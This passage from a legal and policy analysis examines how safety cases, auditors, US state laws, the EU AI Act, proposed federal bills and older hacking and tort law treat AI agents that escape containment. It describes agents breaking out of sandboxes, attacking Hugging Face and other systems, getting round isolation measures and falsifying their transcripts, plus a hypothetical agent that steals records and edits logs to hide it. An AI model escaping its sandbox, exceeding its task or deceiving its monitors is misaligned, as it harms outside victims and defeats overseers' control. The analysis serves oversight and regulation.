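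Safety cases also require the operator to explain how its safeguards work together, whereas a checklist would only record that each one exists. OpenAI now has three layers in the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network cut-off. If each layer had a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. But if one administrator's account controlled all three, anyone who obtained it could switch them all off, so the combined risk would be at least the chance of that account being compromised, which could be far higher than one in a million.

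The operator writes its own safety case, and persuasive writing can hide gaps in the evidence. A safety case also needs a reviewer with the skill and authority to reject it. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, so both bodies belong to the organisation that wants to train the model. A checklist is easier to review, and could provide some of the evidence for a safety case.

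### What an outside auditor can verify

With enough access, an auditor can try to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox, set off a canary without warning, and time the response. The auditor can also stage boundary crossings to test the monitors and compare a sample of receipts with the network logs. AISI's Control Red Team does some of this work by attacking AI companies' internal monitors.

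It is harder to audit whether a sandbox held in the past. Finding it sealed on the day of the visit doesn't show that it was sealed last month, and an auditor usually can't tell whether a company has handed over all its transcripts. The auditor can't count on victims to complain, either. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. An auditor also can't certify that a sandbox has no undiscovered flaws, or that the next model will fail to find them.

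The US agencies recommend independent external auditors, and Anthropic planned to have METR review its incidents. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established security firms. Those firms probably know more about networks and incident response, while METR has more experience with model behaviour, so a thorough audit may need both. Evaluators also need checking, because the faults of 2026 included Irregular's open connection and AISI's test design.

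Auditors also depend on companies for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in September, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. A minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but this access still depends on voluntary agreements. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers.

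## How AI laws and bills define a containment failure

A statute can require companies to report containment failures, but the current definitions leave many of them out. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory is testing a new model's hacking skills in a sandbox. The agent finds a flaw in the proxy, reaches the internet, breaks into a dental equipment company's customer database and copies 20,000 records. The breach injures nobody and costs the company $200,000 to clean up. The laboratory's staff later find the records among the agent's files. The agent has crossed a boundary, defeated a control, exceeded its task and caused harm. The US agencies would presumably call this an SI control incident, but it is much less clear that the law requires the laboratory to report it.

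### Three states with one definition

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model". This is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds:

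- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

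A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

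The database theft clearly falls outside most of this list. The Act doesn't define losing control of a model, but whether the laboratory did so doesn't matter here because nobody was hurt. Stolen data could count toward the $1 billion because the Act includes intangible property, but the dental company's costs are one five-thousandth of that amount.

Deception is the only possible trigger under SB 53. If the agent also edited its logs to hide the theft from the laboratory's monitor, the law's testing exception might not apply. The exception covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skills isn't obviously designed to make a model deceive the people running it. The exception would probably apply if the laboratory had asked the agent to escape and hide the evidence.

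Even then, the deception has to show materially increased catastrophic risk. The laboratory's lawyer could argue that stealing a list of dentists is not evidence of a risk of 50 deaths. An official could reply that an agent that breaks out and hides the evidence is the kind that might cause them. The Act doesn't settle this argument, and the laboratory initially decides whether to file a report. This uncertainty helps explain why Fischer and Presta found no AI breakout that clearly met the states' definitions.

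None of the four categories mentions a sandbox, a network or a declared boundary. The nearest term is the developer's "controls", which are whatever the developer chose to install. If a laboratory gave its agent unrestricted internet access and monitored nothing, the agent would have very few controls to subvert.

New York copied this definition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the governor had threatened to veto the state's RAISE Act or replace all of it with the Californian law. The compromise replaced much of the act's text with California's. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories and the same narrow exception, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

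The states differ more in their reporting deadlines than in their definitions. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and a developer might argue that it hasn't discovered one until its investigation is complete. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it would be hard to justify a late report by citing a slow investigation. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

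New York's Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which takes effect the same day, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in all of them. If so, the gap in the definition also applies nationwide.

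### Enforcing the developer's own promises

The state laws also address containment indirectly. Each requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

If the laboratory had promised in its framework to run hacking tests only on networks with no outside connection, its use of the proxy might break the law, whether or not it had to report the theft. New York can fine a large developer that violates its own framework up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

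However, the developer writes the framework, so a careful lawyer would advise it to avoid promises that specific. A company that promised only to use "appropriate isolation" would be much harder to catch breaking its promise. Illinois's auditors will be able to see unredacted documents and assess internal controls, but they will still measure the company against a standard it largely wrote itself.

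Large developers must also send the states, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The database theft could appear in one of these summaries if the laboratory decided to assess it.

### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

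- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The harm thresholds are much lower than the Californian definition of catastrophic risk, since a single death is enough.

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that lawmakers wrote this definition of a serious incident for AI systems, not models. The Act treats a model as essentially a set of weights, and a system as something that puts a model to some use. Lawmakers first planned to regulate only systems with a particular purpose, such as a program that reads medical scans. They added rules for models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but reused the definition without adapting it.

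The definition fits a faulty medical scan reader, which might lead to a patient's death, better than it fits the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining category is harm to property, which in this context seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report.

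The dental company's database contains no physical property either. But the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, so if the records include Europeans' personal data, the laboratory might have to consider fundamental rights. It would then have to judge how serious the breach was.

The European Commission's guidelines try to close the gap by extending "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Although this could mean only attacks on the model, the Commission's examples include "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters, and LawAI points out that the prefix "self-" makes sense only if the model can be the attacker. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice is clearer. Companies that sign it, including OpenAI, agree to report when their model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach.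 That describes the database theft well, but the Code is voluntary and the guidelines do not bind courts.

Neither document makes clear when a breach is serious. LawAI suggests looking at what made the Hugging Face attack unusual. The models defeated their isolation from the internet, about 700 agents took part, the agents got around measures meant to keep them apart, and some falsified their own transcripts. The falsified transcripts also make the attack a closer fit for the states' deception category than for any injury-based one. The dental case involves a single agent and a small company, so the laboratory could plausibly call it minor.

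The EU AI Act has no exception for tests. It requires adversarial testing, so LawAI sees no reason to excuse a provider just because it had lowered a model's safeguards for an evaluation. The Act is harder to apply to unreleased models because it mainly covers models on the EU market. An internal research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. LawAI argues that the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to describe the internal model's part too. The laboratory in the dental case has no released model, so this argument would not apply to it.

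The American states take the opposite approach and cover an unreleased model if its training used enough computing power. Even this approach might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. LawAI says public information doesn't establish whether OpenAI's research model passed the threshold.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but another case suggests this is weak evidence that the duty works. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded the public registry for Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason.

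### Who has to report the database theft

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office |
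| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Lowest threshold | One injury, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | One death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among others |
| Exception for tests | Only for deception, in a test designed to elicit it | As in California | As in California | None |
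| Names a boundary | No | No | No | No |
| Report of the database theft | Not required, unless the agent also used deception that meets the test | As in California | As in California | Doubtful under the Act's wording; more likely under the guidelines and Code |

### Rewriting California's definition

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hackings like the recent ones. He also asked for ways to require outside evaluators and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The recommendations were due on 16 November. Two days later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the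 state's next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. Recommendations can't amend a statute, so a wider definition needs the legislature. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special session.

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and the developers the Act covers. This review would not have fixed this problem, because it does not include the definition of a critical safety incident.

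LawAI has proposed a replacement that would make these events reportable when they happen, whether or not anyone is harmed:

- unauthorised access to unreleased weights, or the copying or alteration of them
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it

The laboratory would have to report the database theft on two grounds, because the agent got past the proxy and then attacked a company. Having both grounds is useful because if someone had left the proxy switched off, the agent would have circumvented nothing, as in Anthropic's incidents, but the break-in would still be a reportable cyberattack.

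The list might not cover the copying of a database that has no password, because an agent that left its environment through an open connection and copied the data would arguably have neither circumvented a control nor attacked anything. LawAI would also require reports of near misses, and of any other incident that the developer believes has a material bearing on public safety, public health or national security. That could cover the copying, but if the database were only a list of dentists, the developer might sincerely believe that the incident had no such bearing.

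A wider definition also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. LawAI would therefore require reasonable procedures for detecting them. It would also let the state demand records and testimony. SB 53 now requires only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. LawAI also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold.

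### The proposals in Congress

None of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Each would either define a containment failure differently or leave the definition to someone else.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The maximum penalties would be $2 million a day for having no kill switch and $20 million a day for ignoring an order, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, would decide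 which companies, models and incidents the bill covers.

Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the bill doesn't appear to be a response to that attack. The bill deals with a different stage of the problem from a containment standard. A kill switch could stop the dental company's attacker from going on to another victim, but it couldn't restore the records that were gone by Monday morning.

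The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day, is closer to the state laws. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to a 269-page discussion draft published seven weeks earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that Trahan called the Hugging Face attack a case of a model "escaping containment" and a reason for federal standards.

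Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, which may help her, but any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to be reintroduced.

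Anthropic has given members of Congress its own draft bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes two separate reporting duties. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report any "imminent enumerated risk".

The draft sets its highest threshold for blocking a model. The government could block one only if it could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

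| Proposal | Status | What it would do | The database theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Require a kill switch and allow emergency shutdown orders | Depends on CISA's rules |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July; under revision | Require incident reports and independent evaluation | Depends on the revised definition |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft as of early November | Require incident reports; let a judge halt the most dangerous models | Reportable only if it counts as a major incident; far below the threshold for halting a model, unless it revealed a much larger danger |
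| Senate proposal | Under negotiation, with no published text in mid-September | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models | Probably outside a duty limited to catastrophic risks |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced in September | Tell NIST to write standards for securing agents | Depends on NIST's standards |

### Naming a technology, setting an outcome or requiring care

Legislators who want to prevent the database theft, rather than just hear about it, could write the duty in three ways.

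A law could name a technology, for example by requiring hacking tests to run in a monitored virtual machine with no internet connection. Compliance would be easy to inspect, as with a prescriptive checklist, and an inspector could find the proxy before an agent did. An opinion article in Common Dreams makes a related argument for rules about permissions, because a regulator can observe whether a system can reach a protected database or execute code. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *Out of Bounds* in August 2026 in response to the summer's incidents. According to a summary by UDLAP Observatorio Global, also titled *Out of Bounds*, Mehta's analysis calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reports of breaches during testing and stronger requirements for evaluations.

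A law that names a technology may continue to require it after agents have learned to defeat it. The law could also forbid a better design that its drafters hadn't thought of. Some tests need an outside connection, so the legislature would have to write exceptions, which other laboratories would then try to use.

An outcome rule might forbid a laboratory from letting its agents enter anyone else's systems without permission. The laboratory would be liable for a theft by its agents whatever sandbox it had used, and the rule would still make sense in ten years. However, the rule would treat a laboratory that had done everything possible the same as one that had been careless. It would also take effect only after the theft, unless the penalty was large enough to change behaviour beforehand. Setting the threshold at 50 deaths avoids punishing small mistakes, but then the law does not cover the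 small incidents that might have given a warning.

Senate negotiators have discussed the remaining option, a duty of care. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A court would then ask whether a careful laboratory would have trusted that proxy. The answer can change as people learn more. After the Hugging Face attack, a laboratory would struggle to claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent breaking through an internal service. But the laboratory can't be sure in advance how much care is enough, and judges would have few comparable laboratories to measure it against.

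A statute could combine these approaches by setting the outcome, requiring reasonable care in achieving it, and leaving the technical details to an agency that can revise them. The Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST some of that technical work by directing it to publish standards, guidelines and best practices on AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

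The state laws already contain another way to bring in technical guidance. California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer may then follow the federal document instead, but failing to meet it becomes a violation of state law. Otherwise voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on that developer. The US agencies' October practices cover far more incidents than the state definitions, but they may not qualify as written because they leave reporting optional.

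### Definitions that date, or that suit the developer

The main objection to a fixed definition is that technology soon makes it outdated. SB 53 was less than a year old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Its computing threshold may soon be outdated, since LawAI expects more efficient training to produce models that use fewer than 10^26 operations but are more capable than today's best. LawAI proposes letting California's Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

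Giving an agency the power to widen a definition carries a risk, because the agency can usually narrow it too, and companies will lobby for the version they prefer. Officials may also depend on developers for technical advice. A legislature could limit this risk by letting the agency add categories but not remove those in the statute.

A definition can also suit developers from the start. Anthropic's draft is an obvious example to examine because the company had several incidents of its own in 2026. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage or deaths on the scale the draft requires before a model can be blocked. The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting while California is considering a wider definition.

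The draft's high threshold for halting a model is defensible. A halt is a drastic step that could affect millions of customers, so a high threshold makes more sense there than for filing a report. The threshold also concerns future risk, so a harmless escape could in principle justify a court order if it revealed a much greater danger. Anthropic's figures also resemble those California had already adopted. But a high threshold for halting a model makes early reporting more important, and the draft's value as a containment law would depend heavily on what counts as a "major" incident.

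Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem either. After a panel recorded in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called companies' voluntary reports "insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate.

Basing definitions on facts that outsiders can check helps prevent them from being self-serving. SB 53 already directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions of a frontier model that people other than the developer can verify. By the same test, LawAI's list would be better than the current definition of an incident. The dental company could show from its own records that someone had copied its database, but it would have no way to challenge the laboratory's view that the theft showed no increase in catastrophic risk.

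## How existing law treats authorisation, escape and contained use

The dental equipment company could call the police or sue the laboratory even if no AI law required anyone to report the theft. Lawyers would then argue over older rules about unauthorised access to computers and dangerous things that escape. Biosafety law is also relevant because it defines containment.

### Gates and written rules

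The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and so obtains information. The Act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2021). A stranger who guesses a payroll clerk's password therefore has no authorization, while a clerk who logs in properly and then breaks into the directors' files exceeds it.

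The Supreme Court narrowed the second phrase in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police officer in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not broken the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that someone who may obtain information for one purpose does not violate the Act by obtaining it for another. Justice Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*), meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area of it.

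For an AI agent, the question is whether a prompt can be a gate. Suppose the company with the coding agent tells it to work only on the billing repository, but gives it a token that opens every repository. An employee with the same instruction and token who read the payroll code would break the company's rule, but probably not the CFAA, because the token left that gate up where a narrower token would have closed it.

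The answer could change if courts accept written rules as gates, a question the Supreme Court left open in a footnote. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* notes that the Court did not specify how a wrongdoer has to get round the gate. It also describes the Court's worry that guilt could depend on whether an employer had phrased a policy as a limit on use or on access. Anthropic's new prompt wording, which forbids internet access instead of just saying there is none, may well affect what a model does, but neither wording is a gate on a purely technical reading of *Van Buren*.

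Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gives written rules more weight. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. In *Allison*, a 1999 extradition case, an American Express employee's computer let her open any customer's account, but she had permission to open only the accounts assigned to her. The House of Lords held that opening the others could be an offence. If the coding agent were a British employee, the instruction about the billing repository could therefore limit its authority even without a technical barrier.

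### The operator's permission and the target's

An operator can only give an agent permission that the operator has. Under section 17 of the British Act, a person's access is unauthorised unless they control access to the data or have consent from someone who does. A laboratory that told its agent "you may attack anything you can reach" would therefore not authorise it to access anything on the dental company's server. An agent that ignored its prompt and read a public web page would exceed its task scope, but its access would probably be legal.

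Permission is harder to work out when a customer sends an agent into their own account. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser with an Assistant that can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon objected and sued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district judge found in March 2026 that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if users had.

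The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the resulting injunction in August. The Assistant took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool, so they did not have to decide whose permission counted.

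A laboratory can probably take only a little comfort from this. In a hacking test, the laboratory sets the task itself, and the traffic comes from machines that it or its contractor runs. Cooley points out that more control over the agent, or direct contact between the company's servers and the target's, might make the company the one that "accesses". On the other hand, Perplexity's users had asked for specific acts on Amazon, while nobody at OpenAI had asked for an attack on Hugging Face. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) stresses that the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs.

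### Intent when no person chose the act

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. When an agent does it, a prosecutor has to find a human or a company that intended the access. No court has decided how to measure intent in such a case, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of hand. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, although he had not directed the program after its release.

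Cohen and colleagues also cite the Morris case, along with a part of the CFAA that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They think a prosecutor could call it reckless to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a restricted link to the internet. This argument seems incomplete, because recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, however inadequately, to keep its agents contained.

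A prosecutor would have a better case against OpenAI, which had two months of warnings, than against Anthropic, which thought its environment was offline. Even so, knowing that agents might escape is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in. A June 2026 executive order directs the US Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases involving AI, but it can't remove the statute's intent requirement.

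British prosecutors would face the same difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) says that the intent required by section 1 of the British Act appears to be missing, and asks whether it should be a crime to release such a system negligently or recklessly. Section 3 covers recklessness about damage to a computer's operation, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

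The first known lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack uses Californian law to try to get round the problem. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that California's hacking law also applies to someone who knowingly causes a computer "to be accessed" without permission. LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

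That law rules out one defence, but LASST presumably still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST also has to show that it was itself injured, since Hugging Face has not joined the suit. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours of work to briefing regulators and the public. It is seeking a court order, not damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

### Escape from a place

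English tort law can hold a defendant liable for the escape of a dangerous thing even if the defendant was not careless and did not intend the escape. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to properly seal old mine shafts they found under the site. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable, although he had not been careless. A lower-court judge had said that someone who brings a thing likely to do mischief onto his land "must keep it in at his peril".

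The House of Lords defined escape in *Read v J Lyons* (1947). Norah Read, an inspector working in a munitions factory, was injured when a shell exploded there. She did not allege negligence, and she lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. Viscount Simon said that escape meant escape from land the defendant occupies or controls to "a place which is outside his occupation or control".

If escape is defined only as leaving the systems OpenAI controls, its agents escaped when they reached systems that belonged to other people. Taking over a virtual machine and breaking into the package service would not count, because OpenAI ran both. Outsiders can easily check this boundary, but under a standard that used it, nothing would count as an escape until the agents had already reached systems outside the company.

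*Transco v Stockport* (2003) shows how narrow the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* has become. A council's water pipe serving a block of flats leaked unnoticed for some time, and the water made an old railway embankment collapse, exposing Transco's gas main. Transco paid to make the main safe and sued the council, but the Lords rejected the claim because piping water to flats was an ordinary use of land. Lord Bingham confined the rule to extraordinary uses that create an exceptionally high danger if something escapes. The Lords also confirmed that the rule protects interests in land and does not cover personal injury.

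A hacking test with the safeguards off might count as an extraordinary use, at least for now, but an office's coding agent probably would not, and such agents will look more ordinary every year. In either case, the rule as it stands wouldn't help the dental company, because it would have lost data rather than the use of its land.

The Court of Appeal added another obstacle in *Stannard v Gore* (2012). A fire started in the wiring of a tyre business, spread to its stock of about 3,000 tyres and destroyed the building next door. The owner of the tyres was not liable under *Rylands*, because the tyres he had brought onto his land had stayed there and only the fire had escaped. An AI laboratory could make the same argument about a model that sent commands to attack somebody else while its weights stayed in the data centre. A containment standard that used the word "escape" would need to cover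 the model's effects as well as the model itself.

English courts also excuse a defendant when a stranger causes the escape in a way the defendant could not have foreseen. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the building's owner was not liable for the flood below. The US agencies' exclusion of prompt injection from SI control incidents rests on a similar idea. The tort excuse is narrower, however, because a defendant can still be liable for a stranger's act that it should have expected, as a laboratory should by now expect prompt injection.

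### Rented servers and a contractor's test environment

"Place" is hard to apply to software. Suppose the laboratory rents virtual machines in a cloud company's data centre, and its agent breaks into another customer's machine in the same building. If the place is the land, the agent has not left it, but a routine message to the laboratory's own server in another town would leave and might count as an escape. It makes more sense to treat the place as the machines and accounts that the laboratory has the right to configure and shut down.

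Control of rented machines is also divided between the provider and the customer. OpenAI's agents used a customer's account at Modal, the cloud provider, to relay traffic. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Modal said that its own platform and isolation had held. Modal controlled the machines and the barriers between customers, while the customer controlled the credentials and what ran in the account. OpenAI controlled none of these, so the agents had escaped under the modified version of *Read*. Deciding who should have kept the agents out would require looking separately at what Modal and the customer each controlled.

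Anthropic's incidents raise the question of who controlled the environment that the agents left. The tests ran in Irregular's environment, with Anthropic's models and prompts, so Anthropic might argue that Irregular controlled it. In *Rylands*, the mill owner could not avoid liability by blaming his contractors, but the reservoir was on land he occupied. It is uncertain how an English court would treat a company that keeps a dangerous thing in someone else's building, and even less certain how it would treat one that keeps it on someone else's network.

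Under a definition based on control, the malicious package that Mythos 5 published would be a simpler case, because the escape happened when the package arrived in the public registry, before any of the 15 systems that ran the code had downloaded it. Lowenstein Sandler emphasises that the model did not reach those systems, or even have information about them. They downloaded the package themselves.

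### Negligence and public nuisance

A claim in negligence does not require an escape. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused damage of a foreseeable kind. Read, who was injured inside the munitions factory, could have sued in negligence if she had been able to prove carelessness. Likewise, a laboratory could be negligent towards a customer if its agent deleted the customer's files without leaving the sandbox.

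Several lawyers think this is the most likely basis for claims over the 2026 incidents. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points to OpenAI's deliberate choice to run models with offensive abilities and no safety classifiers in an environment that turned out to be inadequate. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) adds that breaches will become easier to call foreseeable as they become more common.

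Proving carelessness is difficult when the defendant holds the logs, and some of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the attacks. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that companies use contracts to require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment. That might have helped Anthropic's own customers, but most of the victims had no contract with anyone involved. Cohen and colleagues advise laboratories to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the risks they considered and who approved it. Such a record could help defend a careful laboratory against a charge of recklessness, or show that a careless one had known about the danger.

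Negligence claims may also fail when the loss is purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover in negligence for income they lost after a huge gas leak, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A company that spent heavily on investigating a break-in might face the same argument. No court has yet ruled on this argument in a case about an attack by an AI agent.

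California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning interference that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

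California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids the intent problem and the question of place. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has ruled on the argument.

Even in this case, the penalty would depend on how a court defines an incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but International Business Times UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents, or about $42.5 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions in the Hugging Face attack.

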